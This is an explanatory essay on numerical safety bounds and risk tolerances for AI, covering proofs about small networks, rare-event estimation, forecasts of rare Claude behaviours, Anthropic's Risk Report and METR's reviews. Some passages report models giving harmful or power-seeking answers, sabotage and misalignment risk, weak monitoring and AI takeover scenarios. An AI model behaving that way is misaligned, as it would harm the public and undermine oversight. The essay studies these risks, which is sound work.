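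Gross and colleagues reverse-engineered the networks. Each network gives every number a weight that grows exponentially with the number's size, so the largest number nearly always dominates, and then copies the number with the most weight. A proof can use this to skip most of the inputs. For example, one proof examines only sequences with at most three different numbers and assumes the worst-case order. The table shows average results for 151 networks, with each accuracy bound converted into an upper bound on the error rate.

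| Proof | Operations | Upper bound on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 0.08% |
| Use the division of the network into separate paths | 34 million | 4.7% |
| Also use what the paths do | 2 million | 30% |
| The same, without one technique for combining errors | 2 million | 65% |
| A version that simplifies more of the network | 2 million | 99.9997% |

The second proof takes about one four-millionth of the computation needed to try every input, but its error bound is about 60 times higher. The last bound is practically uninformative, since a network guessing at random would be wrong only 98.4 percent of the time. All the bounds hold for the same networks, which make almost no mistakes.

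The bounds loosen because the explanation of the network leaves out small irregularities that look like noise, and a proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way. Suppose 100 parts of a network each add an error of at most 0.01. If the errors have random signs, the total is typically no more than about 0.1, but without information about the signs, the proven bound can be no lower than 1. With 10,000 parts, the typical total is about 1 and the worst case is 100. Gross and colleagues call such errors "compounding structureless errors" and consider them a key obstacle to extending the method.

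A tighter bound needs a more faithful explanation, so the method can also measure how well people understand a network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method partly for this reason. The method is much further from practical use as a source of safety guarantees, because the specification here was only "name the largest number". Nobody has a comparably exact rule that a proof could use for harm from a language model.

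### Estimates that could stand in for a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, hopes to avoid worst-case assumptions by using heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as independent until someone finds a connection between them. For the delivery robot, a heuristic argument would multiply the two sensors' miss rates and raise the estimate only once someone pointed out that snow blinds both. A proof can't assume independence without first ruling out every hidden connection.

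The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants an algorithm that estimates how often a neural network behaves in some specified way. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that the algorithm would receive a formal explanation of the network's structure, which might be as large as the network and just as hard for people to read. The work is based on the conjecture that such an algorithm can always do at least as well as random sampling, according to a summary of Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*.

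The most important use would be for behaviour too rare to sample. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often a model would predict a particular unlikely word next. The models were transformers with one, two or four layers, given random text of eight kinds, such as strings of Spanish words or computer code. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured them with about four billion runs but allowed each estimation method only 65,536, too few for ordinary sampling, which would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

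One group of methods, called importance sampling, makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a failure requires 20 heads in a row, which has about a one in a million chance. With a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, the failure happens in about 12 percent of attempts. If each failure is counted as (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or about 7.8 in a million, instead of 1, the average over all attempts is the correct one in a million. A few hundred attempts are enough for a good estimate. For a language model, the equivalent of the biased coin is a search for texts that make the word more likely.

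The other group of methods doesn't need to find an example of the failure. One of them splits the model's internal state into two parts, records both for each sampled text, and pairs every first part with every second part. The 65,536 samples yield about four billion artificial states this way. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which may not be true.

Both groups of methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the comparison relied on the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. To score estimates of zero, Wu and Hilton had first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to those probabilities. For the rarest words, importance sampling often finds no examples and returns zero, while the recombining method tends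 to overestimate.

Parulekar and Liu proposed a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. An event with a one in a billion chance might consist of nine steps, each with a one in ten chance once the previous one has happened. Their method was usually more accurate when they penalised errors in both directions equally. When they penalised underestimates more heavily, the recombining method could score better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimates are preferable for a harm bound, but a method that tends to overestimate can still produce an estimate that is too low.

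ARC has meanwhile turned to simpler networks to prove theorems. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for ordinary layered networks with random weights. The algorithm calculates the average value of each neuron, how the neurons vary together and some more complicated statistics, one layer after another, without running any inputs through the network. For networks with a fixed number of layers and n neurons in each, the best version reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling, ignoring constant factors. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, it beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, and its advantage grew as the events being estimated became rarer.

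The theorem limits the average error over randomly drawn networks, so it gives no bound for a particular network. It also doesn't apply to trained networks, which are the ones that matter for safety, because their weights are far from random. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes the agenda in *returning to arc* as "an ambitious bet".

### Forecasting rare behaviour in Claude

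In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues worked with much larger models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their method uses the variation in a model's answers to a repeated question. A model may refuse a question 999 times and then give harmful instructions the next time. Each question therefore has its own probability of getting a harmful answer, and the few questions with the highest probabilities often account for most of the danger.

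Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability in a sample grows with the number of questions in a regular pattern. Suppose the worst of 100 questions succeeds with probability 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴, so that the exponent halves when the number of questions grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 will succeed with probability 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 one time in ten. A developer could therefore predict a serious failure before observing one. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

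Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 test questions about making dangerous chemical and biological substances to predict the worst result among up to 90,000 such questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result 72 percent of the time. They were too low 34 percent of the time, so they can't serve as upper bounds. A simpler statistical method was too low 72 percent of the time. The researchers also forecast how often Claude would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, and these forecasts were usually close to the observed rates. But a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does when it has real power.

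The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, but developers of popular models would have to extrapolate from thousands of questions to billions. The method also assumes that future questions resemble the test questions, but attackers adapt their questions to what works. Jones and colleagues didn't study this adaptation.

### Statistical certificates

Unlike a forecast of this kind, a statistical certificate has a guaranteed error limit, but only for failure rates that the sample is large enough to reveal. The developer chooses a source of prompts and a rule for recognising bad answers, then draws prompts at random. If 10,000 prompts produce 20 bad answers, the observed rate is 0.2 percent and the 95 percent upper bound is about 0.29 percent. With no bad answers, the bound would be 0.03 percent. The number of prompts needed doesn't depend on the model's size, so anyone who can run the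 most advanced models can calculate this bound for them.

Some verifiers in the 2026 competition use a related idea, conformal prediction, which can handle larger networks than their proofs can. In the simplest version, the user runs a network on 999 random inputs and records the largest error. Another input from the same source has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a larger error, because each of the 1,000 inputs was equally likely to produce the largest one. The method requires no knowledge of the network's structure.

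The bounds in these certificates are still too high for severe harms. Testing a million prompts without a bad answer gives a bound of three bad answers per million. Jones and colleagues point out that language models answer billions of queries a day, and at one billion a day this bound allows 3,000 bad answers. That may be acceptable for wrong cooking advice but not for instructions for making a pathogen. The bounds also hold only if prompts are drawn at random, but an attacker who finds one prompt that works can keep using it.

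He et al. want to extend the statistical approach to robots and self-driving cars. Under "provable probabilistic safety", developers would prove that the average failure rate over all scenarios is below a chosen threshold, and then keep lowering the threshold. They consider a proof for every scenario impractical for such systems, and note that nobody has established that a self-driving car will never crash on real roads. They suggest assuming a reasonable worst case for influences that react to the machine, such as people who try to defeat its safety measures. For other influences, such as the weather, developers would estimate probabilities from data.

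The bound would then depend on the probabilities assumed in the simulation. Suppose a car crashes only on ice, and the simulation includes ice on 1 percent of trips when the real figure is 2 percent. The calculated crash rate would be half the real one, however many trips the developers simulated. He and colleagues present a roadmap for solving such problems, but a developer would still have to carry it out for a particular car.

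### Can anyone yet give strong assurance about frontier AI?

In April 2025, more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The result, the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), describes formal proofs and numerical risk bounds as promising but concludes that they cannot yet give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

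The results from 2026 support the same conclusion. The largest network in the verification competition was an image classifier far smaller than GPT-3, and Ladner and Althoff had to verify GPT-2 layer by layer. Estimates for one-in-a-billion events come from transformers with at most four layers, where researchers could check the answers by brute force. Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in an even smaller simulation, with 1,024 theories. Testing gives valid bounds for frontier models, but they are far too loose for catastrophic harm and hold only for a fixed source of prompts.

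The *Singapore Consensus* includes in its list of techniques proofs about code that AI writes and about the software that contains an AI. This part has dated faster than the rest because by late 2026 AI could produce proofs about ordinary software on a large scale. Developers could use such proofs to show that the software around a model has no memory errors that an attacker or the model itself could exploit. But a model with permission to send emails can do harm through emails alone, and proofs about the surrounding software don't bound the probability of that harm.

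## Who decides how much risk is acceptable once there is a number?

Engineers who prove that a delivery robot never hits anyone still decide how much risk to accept, because the proof depends on their assumptions. If they assume that nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second, they accept the risk to running children without saying how large it is. Publishing a bound of one collision in a million deliveries instead would let anyone ask whether that is low enough.

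Deciding whether a risk is acceptable requires a risk tolerance, which is the probability of a given harm that someone has decided to accept. This tolerance can't be derived mathematically. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set it, ideally through collective deliberation, and want developers of the most dangerous systems to have to show that they meet it. In other safety-critical industries, they write, a developer has to list the assumptions behind a safety figure, and regulators or the public can challenge any of them. Their paper focuses mostly on technical questions and doesn't work out who would deliberate about AI, or how.

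### How often and how bad

One tolerance for all harms would not be enough, since people accept a small accident more readily than a large one. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore borrow the societal risk curve, which sets a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size. A common form is

F(N) ≤ C / Nᵃ,

where F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. C sets the overall strictness, and a sets how quickly the limit tightens for larger accidents. If a is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times as rare.

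Dutch guidance for sites that handle dangerous chemicals long used a limit on accident frequency that fell with the square of the number of deaths. It allowed an accident with ten or more deaths at most once in 100,000 years per site, and one with 100 or more deaths at most once in ten million years. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested in 2001 that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single industrial site should happen at most once in 5,000 years.

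Neither regulator had human extinction in mind, and their figures give strange results when extended that far. With an a of 1, the British figure would allow an accident that kills eight billion people about once in 800 billion years, and the Dutch formula would allow one about every 6 × 10²² years. No safety argument could show that a risk is this low, because the chance of a flaw in the argument would be far larger. Anyone who wants a tolerance for the worst harms from AI therefore has to choose a new one.

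### Targets in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe ask that a failure condition that would destroy an airliner occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. They based this figure on past experience, when serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one serious accident in ten million flight hours for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them.

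The target is thus based on a safety record that passengers already tolerated. It is also less strict than it sounds, because system failures would still destroy five airliners a year if airlines flew 50 million hours a year and every aircraft just met the target. In recent years, the actual number has usually been lower.

Individual estimates have sometimes been badly wrong. Boeing did not classify an unintended activation of the 737 MAX's new flight control software as catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. After the first, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, a decision that few passengers knew of.

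The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals in 1986, after years of public comment. Under these goals, a nuclear plant should raise a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident by no more than 0.1 percent. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of accidental death each year, so the limit comes to about 5 in 10 million a year. The commission's staff use one case of serious core damage in 10,000 reactor-years as an engineering benchmark.

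By the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Five had suffered a core meltdown: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years, more than three times the benchmark rate. But a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so there were three separate accidents. At the benchmark rate, one would expect about 1.5 accidents, and three or more would happen by chance about 18 percent of the time.

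An earlier estimate, from a large 1975 study led by Norman Rasmussen, looks worse. It put the chance of a meltdown in American reactors at one in 20,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, the world would have had only about a 4 percent chance of three or more accidents by 2011. The comparison is a little unfair, because the study did not cover reactors like Chernobyl's. Even so, the nuclear and aviation industries could check their estimates against thousands of reactor-years and millions of flights, while an AI developer estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened has no similar record to use.

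### Per answer, per person or per year

A tolerance also needs a unit, such as per answer or per year. Suppose a chatbot causes a serious injury with probability one in a million per answer. At a billion answers a day, the expected number of injuries is 1,000 a day, or 365,000 a year. To bring this down to one a year, the developer would need a bound of about one in 365 billion per answer.

At the same level of risk, if 500 million people each get two answers a day, each person has about a one in 1,400 chance of injury per year. A user may find this acceptable and a health minister may not, even though both have the correct figure.

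The number of answers matters even more for a harm that can happen only once, such as the release of a pathogen that starts a pandemic. A system that gives a billion answers a day gives about 700,000 a minute. If each answer has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing the pandemic, the chance that it starts within the first minute is about 50 percent.

Developers also have to say what they are comparing the risk with. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), part of the company's regular assessment of catastrophic risk, distinguishes marginal risk, which its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, from absolute risk, which the industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. The two can differ greatly. Suppose that five companies offer models that could each help a terrorist equally well, and that the chance of an attack is 1 percent as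 long as at least one of these models is available. Withdrawing any single model would not change that chance, so every company could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero. A tolerance that applies only to marginal risk would therefore permit all five models. Anthropic avoids this problem by assessing both kinds of risk.

### What people have asked of AI developers

A few researchers have proposed numerical limits. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed-safe AI, has argued in talks and interviews that the chance of AI causing human extinction should be no more than about one in 100 million per year. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 80 deaths a year, not counting people who would have been born later. His limit is about 8,000 times looser than the extended British figure.

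Max Tegmark has asked companies to calculate the probability that people lose control of a very powerful AI, which he calls the Compton constant. Somebody would still have to decide how high a probability is acceptable. The name refers to Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the first atomic bomb. According to the writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Other physicists on the project disputed that there had been any such figure.

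In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung more cautiously proposed that companies define how much risk is too much and use that to help decide which model capabilities require extra protection. Day-to-day decisions would rest mainly on those capability thresholds, because risk estimates are still too unreliable. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes quantitative risk assessment for AI as an open research problem. It notes that developers often define thresholds by the results of model evaluations, and suggests that even competitors could gain from agreeing on thresholds.

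The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to officially requiring a risk tolerance. Developers who sign its safety chapter must define tiers of risk, justify them, and explain how they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves. They must define the tiers by a model's capabilities and may add estimates of risk, either as numbers or in words such as "moderate". California's law on frontier AI sets a numerical threshold for the size of a catastrophe but not for its probability.

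Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, sorted models into levels by what they could do, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe. Companies' own frameworks mostly follow this pattern, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind use similar thresholds. Elon Musk's xAI added numerical limits in August 2025, though they concern test results. The table compares the proposals and rules.

| Source | What the limit or threshold concerns | Numbers it contains |
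|---|---|---|
| Russell's proposal | Human extinction caused by AI | Probability of about one in 100 million per year |
| EU code of practice | Tiers that each developer defines | No required probability |
| California's frontier AI law | Harm large enough to count as catastrophic | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Capabilities that could lead to severe harm | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but no probability |
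| Google DeepMind's framework | Capabilities | No probability |
| Anthropic's policy (2026) | Capabilities, with risk rated in words | A doubling in the pace of AI research, but no probability |
| xAI's framework (2025) | Answers to forbidden requests in tests | Fewer than one in 20 |

Only Russell's proposal limits the probability of a harm. xAI's limit is also a probability, but of a bad answer in a test. A model that barely met this limit would answer about 50,000 of every million forbidden requests, and the number of people hurt would depend on who made the requests and what they did with the answers.

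A capability threshold is easier to test than a numerical limit on risk, and developers can act on it before anyone gets hurt. But it rests on an unstated judgement about how much risk is acceptable. If a model needs stronger protection only once it can substantially help an amateur make a known weapon, whoever set that threshold has also accepted the risk from weaker help.

### Anthropic's "low" risk and METR's review

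In the February edition, Anthropic itself estimated four catastrophic risks, decided how much risk was acceptable and weighed the benefits. It rated the risks of sabotage by its own models and of help with known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from automated research as "very low". It rated new kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The company concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", arguing that staying at the frontier lets it do potentially beneficial things.

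In a footnote to the February edition, Anthropic gives a proportional increase of 50 percent or more as an example of a "very large" increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. A 50 percent increase would add one percentage point to a 2 percent chance, but only one in two million to a one in a million chance. Because the figure is a ratio, the amount of added risk depends on the starting probability, which people dispute.

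Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in the edition published on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This category replaced the sabotage category. The rating covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Model 2, which it does not plan to release.

The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that remains after its safeguards have acted. Anthropic breaks this total down by type of misalignment. For each type, it multiplies the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. The overall argument implied a "very low" risk, but Anthropic raised the rating to "low" to allow for uncertainty, much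 as a numerical estimate can be corrected for the chance that the argument behind it is flawed.

But the probabilities being multiplied are expressed in words. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe misalignment that broadly affects a model's behaviour and is still unknown to the company is "very unlikely". If it exists, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these phrases to mean a 1 percent chance of misalignment and a 70 percent chance of preventing the harm, which leaves a 0.3 percent chance of catastrophic harm. Another might take them to mean 0.1 percent and 90 percent, which leaves a 0.01 percent chance, 30 times lower.

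The two claims also affect each other. thezvi objects that if such misalignment exists, Anthropic has failed to detect it, and a company that misses a problem is less likely to prevent its effects. The second reader's 90 percent would then be too high when the misalignment exists, which is when the figure matters.

METR reviewed this part of the August edition in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' still-limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the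 public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their own conclusions.

METR had reached a similar position on the February edition. It would probably have rejected the "very low" rating for automated research on Anthropic's evidence alone, which included a staff survey in which the company counted a missing answer as a "no". It accepted the rating because its own tests, and the absence of reports that the model had automated any important field, suggested that the model wasn't capable enough. In both reviews, METR accepted the rating largely because of what the models could not yet do, a reason that becomes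 weaker with each more capable model.

A model can cross a capability threshold while its risk is still low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. It also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. That threshold is meant to give a warning before the risk becomes high, but it doesn't set how much risk is acceptable after a model crosses it.

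METR and Anthropic may not even mean the same thing by "low". One could mean 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 100,000, a hundredfold difference that a computed bound would reveal. A bound would also make it clear what to do when an assumption fails. In February, Anthropic's protections against known biological weapons included classifiers that block dangerous answers. The Next Web reports that these classifiers did not run on the company's chats with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026, a gap that covered 133 million chats. The gap may not have added much risk, because contractors may be much less likely than anonymous users to want such a weapon. With a numerical bound, though, the developer would have to recalculate, whereas it can leave a word such as "low" unchanged.

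### Three objections to numerical limits

Many safety engineers distrust precise figures for events that nobody has observed. In 1978, for example, a review led by the physicist Harold Lewis found that the Rasmussen study of reactor risk had greatly understated its own uncertainty, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary the following year. If reactor experts could make this mistake, an estimate of "one in 100 million per year" for AI could mislead people badly.

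Describing risk in words instead of numbers doesn't remove that uncertainty. The Lewis review could criticise the Rasmussen study in detail because the study contained figures and showed how they were reached. A developer can also publish a range, such as "between one in 1,000 and one in a million", and compare the upper end with the risk tolerance. False precision is mainly a reason to use wide ranges and cautious upper limits. It becomes a reason to avoid numbers altogether when the honest range runs from nearly 0 to 1, which may be the case for some of the worst harms from AI.

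People can also choose numbers so that their own project passes. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's managers, who decided when to launch, had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 flights, while its working engineers had put it nearer one in 100. NASA flew the shuttle 135 times in all and lost two, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

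AI developers have similar incentives, and they can change the threshold as well as the estimate. Anthropic lists updated thresholds for automated research and new weapons in its August edition. The blogger thezvi considers the first change fine but worries that the second depends only on whether a model can replace scarce human experts, and so leaves out other routes to a weapon. If any leading company's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the blogger expects the company to change the threshold or find a way around it. The blogger also expects such companies to act on an obvious danger that the wording misses.

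The usual remedy is for one body to set the tolerance before the results arrive, the developer to make the estimate, and somebody else to check it. Nuclear regulation works roughly like this. For Anthropic's ratings, only the checking is partly independent. thezvi points out that a trust with a formal role in governing the company could have asked for an external review of the August edition and did not, although METR reviewed parts of it. Separating the roles can't stop a developer from producing a convenient estimate. But if the limit is fixed, a developer that wants to pass has to distort the evidence, which outsiders can check, instead of quietly adjusting the standard.

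The objection about consent is harder to answer. Airline passengers choose to fly, and most of them benefit. People who live near a reactor may not have chosen it, but they can vote for the government that licenses it. A catastrophic AI failure could kill people in countries with no influence over the developer, who would not have agreed to any probability of it. On Buck's account, Compton accepted a risk for everyone alive without asking them.

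Dalrymple and colleagues reply that explicit specifications and guarantees make democratic control easier, because outsiders can inspect and dispute them. They add that countries that don't trust each other could verify each other's systems, as they have done under nuclear treaties. These are good reasons to state a tolerance openly, but they don't show that the people exposed to the risk have consented to it. No existing institution can accept a risk of extinction on behalf of the whole world. A limit on the risk to each individual, like the one for people near American reactors, would at least prevent a large benefit to some from justifying a large risk to others.

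People also need evidence to deliberate about risk. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and its account of what was missing. There may be good reasons for such secrecy, since details of how to speed up AI research could be dangerous. But citizens who are supposed to decide whether a risk is acceptable would have to take METR's word for how large it is.

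### Have bounds forced anyone to state a tolerance?

No developer of frontier AI has yet had to compare a computed bound on catastrophic harm with a limit, because no such bound exists for its models. xAI did set a numerical limit, but on something it could easily measure. In the exploding bandit experiment, Bengio and colleagues varied the limits to compare guardrails. Users of LawZero's theorem likewise have to choose for themselves how much a predictor may add to the odds of harm.

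In aviation and nuclear power, engineers could calculate failure probabilities before regulators set numerical targets. The calculations made the targets possible, but companies had to meet them only because regulators could ground an aircraft or refuse a licence. The nearest equivalent in AI is the code of practice, which a developer can still satisfy with risk tiers that contain no probability.

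## Is a computable bound an advance or the same gap under a new name?

A risk tolerance is useful only if the figure compared with it holds in the real world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library, doubts that guaranteed-safe AI can supply such a figure. Developers who verify a system against a world model must still show that the model matches reality, so, as Hatfield-Dodds writes in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Supporters reply that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and that their approach at least requires developers to write those beliefs down.

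### The case that the gap has only moved

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024), the longest published critique, uses the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars as one of its main examples. Engineers used a formal verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their guarantee didn't cover the descent itself, or even a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 percent of the failure risk to software. Perfect software would therefore cut a 50 percent chance of failure only to about 40 percent.

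Dickson doubts that anyone can model the rest. Precisely predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation are missing too. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the result took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would need about 1.4 billion terabytes. For misinformation, it isn't even clear what to model, because a chatbot's answer could end up in a political speech or in an email to anybody.

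One difficulty raised in the discussion under Dickson's post arises without any physics or biology. Programmers can prove that a program has no memory errors, or that it never runs two motors against each other, but proving that it harms nothing elsewhere is much harder. One commenter imagined a program whose ordinary requests trigger an unknown bug in an old database server on the internet. To rule this out, the world model would have to include every system the program might reach and its undiscovered bugs. A rule that the program may not affect anything would be easy to state but would make the program useless.

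Dickson also objects to the word "guarantee". Engineers who calculate how likely a bridge is to fail call the result an estimate, and an estimate that a DNA synthesis machine makes a dangerous pathogen 1 percent of the time is much less interesting than a guarantee that it never will. Supporters have loosened the word. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) extended part of the British programme beyond sound bounds to estimates that become correct only in the limit, as long as their developers also use adversarial training. One person who works on guaranteed-safe AI later said the name is a misnomer if the approach is only one imperfect layer of protection among several.

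### Is the harm bound circular?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* makes the charge more precise for the harm bounds of Bengio and colleagues, which require the true theory to be among those considered. Checking this for an AI in the open world would mean confirming that one of the theories describes everything relevant to harm. Anyone who could do that would already know that the world model was adequate, which was the hard part of the safety problem. The note calls the condition and the guarantee "co-circular" and adds that if the condition fails, no weaker guarantee is left. LessWrong automatically rejected the note under its rule against text written with the help of language models, so it may have had little scrutiny, but readers can check the argument themselves.

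"Circular" is too strong. Suppose the builders of a delivery robot know that its camera misses each person independently and at a fixed rate, but don't know the rate. The set of all rates from 0 to 1 is certain to include the true one, and data can then narrow it down. Knowing that a set contains the truth can be much easier than knowing which member is true, and the mathematics of harm bounds uses data to get from the first towards the second. The builders must still know that the misses are independent and the rate is fixed, and a camera that fails at night breaks both assumptions. For an AI in the open world, the note is right that the remaining condition, that the set contains the truth, is about as hard to check as safety itself.

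The claim that nothing is left when the condition fails is also too strong. Suppose the true theory is missing, but one listed theory is so close to it that no event's probability over the whole period of use differs by more than η. If the chance of wrongly dropping a true theory is at most δ, the chance of dropping this one is at most

δ + η,

which is 6 percent if δ is 5 percent and η is 1 percent. The theory also understates the total chance of harm by at most η. So small errors in the theories do only limited damage, but somebody has to establish η, and the theorem gives no way to do it.

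The note says it is not a refutation. It describes the harm bound as a real theorem whose missing conditions are now clear enough to work on.

### The case for an advance

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the objection applies to every safety method. A company that releases a chatbot after testing it assumes that users will behave much as its testers did. If the company states this assumption in a world model, a regulator can dispute it. They also argue that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means.

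They also argue, more boldly, that an accurate world model must be possible. In the most worrying scenarios, an AI takes control by carrying out complicated plans very reliably, which it could do only if the world were predictable enough to plan in. This argument is weaker than it looks. A burglar needs to know only one way into a building and can try a window if the door is locked, but the owner has to know every way in. An AI could likewise succeed with a model that is accurate only along its chosen route. That model might also exist only inside a neural network, in a form that nobody can check.

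Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers Dickson's objections in more detail. Her central idea is sound overapproximation, which means using a model that allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. That can be true without being exact, and establishing it doesn't require complete starting data.

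Ammann applies this to the virus. Her test would compare every protein the virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair could let it into a cell. This would avoid having to simulate a body. If there were 30 viral proteins and 5,000 surface proteins (invented figures), the test would take 150,000 comparisons, each covering a tiny patch of membrane. It would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann concedes that the wider defence system she would build on it is beyond current capabilities.

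The virus example works partly because it narrows the question. A virus that can't enter human cells could still destroy crops, and Dickson had also mentioned sequences inserted into a cell by gene editing. Overapproximation makes a model err toward overestimating harm from the routes its builders included, but it doesn't add routes they left out.

Ammann also rejects the choice between complete certainty and a mere estimate, because a proof can set an upper limit on a probability. She is right about the mathematics, but Dickson objects mainly to the model.

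Omohundro, who proposed provably safe systems with Tegmark, replied under Dickson's post that physicists already know the laws governing everything in ordinary human experience. Engineers work with a stack of models, each justified by the one below it. Another commenter objected that nobody can work out how water freezes under pressure from the basic laws without also measuring real water. Omohundro also pointed to the millions of bridges that people have built safely by following design rules. The reply was that those rules are written for honest engineers, and that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow them all and still succeed.

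Omohundro accepts that hostile AI changes how accurate a model has to be, and gives the Rowhammer attack as an example. An attacker repeatedly reads certain memory cells until bits in neighbouring cells flip, which can reveal secret keys. In the usual digital model of a chip, reading one cell has no effect on another. Omohundro wants engineers to model the electrical effect, work out which access patterns cause it, and have AI rewrite programs to avoid them. This would probably help, but Omohundro could propose it only because somebody had already discovered the attack.

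On DNA synthesis, Omohundro's answer is more convincing. Hatfield-Dodds had said that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark never meant a machine to judge this. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. Engineers could plausibly prove that. The board may be wrong about which sequences are harmful, but everyone would know who made the decision.

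### What can people do with a bound?

Developers who look for a proof and don't find one learn little, because the system may be unsafe, or it may be safe and the proof too difficult. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that a correct formal model can still be very hard to prove anything about. A bound gives people a number they can use, and the table compares what they can do in each case.

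| Task | Without a proof | With a bound | If the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two systems | Neither has a proof | Rank them by proven risk | The ranking can reverse |
| Find the assumption that matters most | See where the proof breaks down | See how much each assumption changes the risk | Works only for assumptions in the model |
| Improve the result with data or computing power | No result until the proof is complete | Tighten the bound step by step | A tighter bound can be false |
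| Notice during use that the model is wrong | Possible if there is a written model | Also possible | Works if the error shows before it does harm |
| Refuse deployment | Refuse every system that lacks a proof | Refuse every system above a limit | Refusals are more reliable than permissions |

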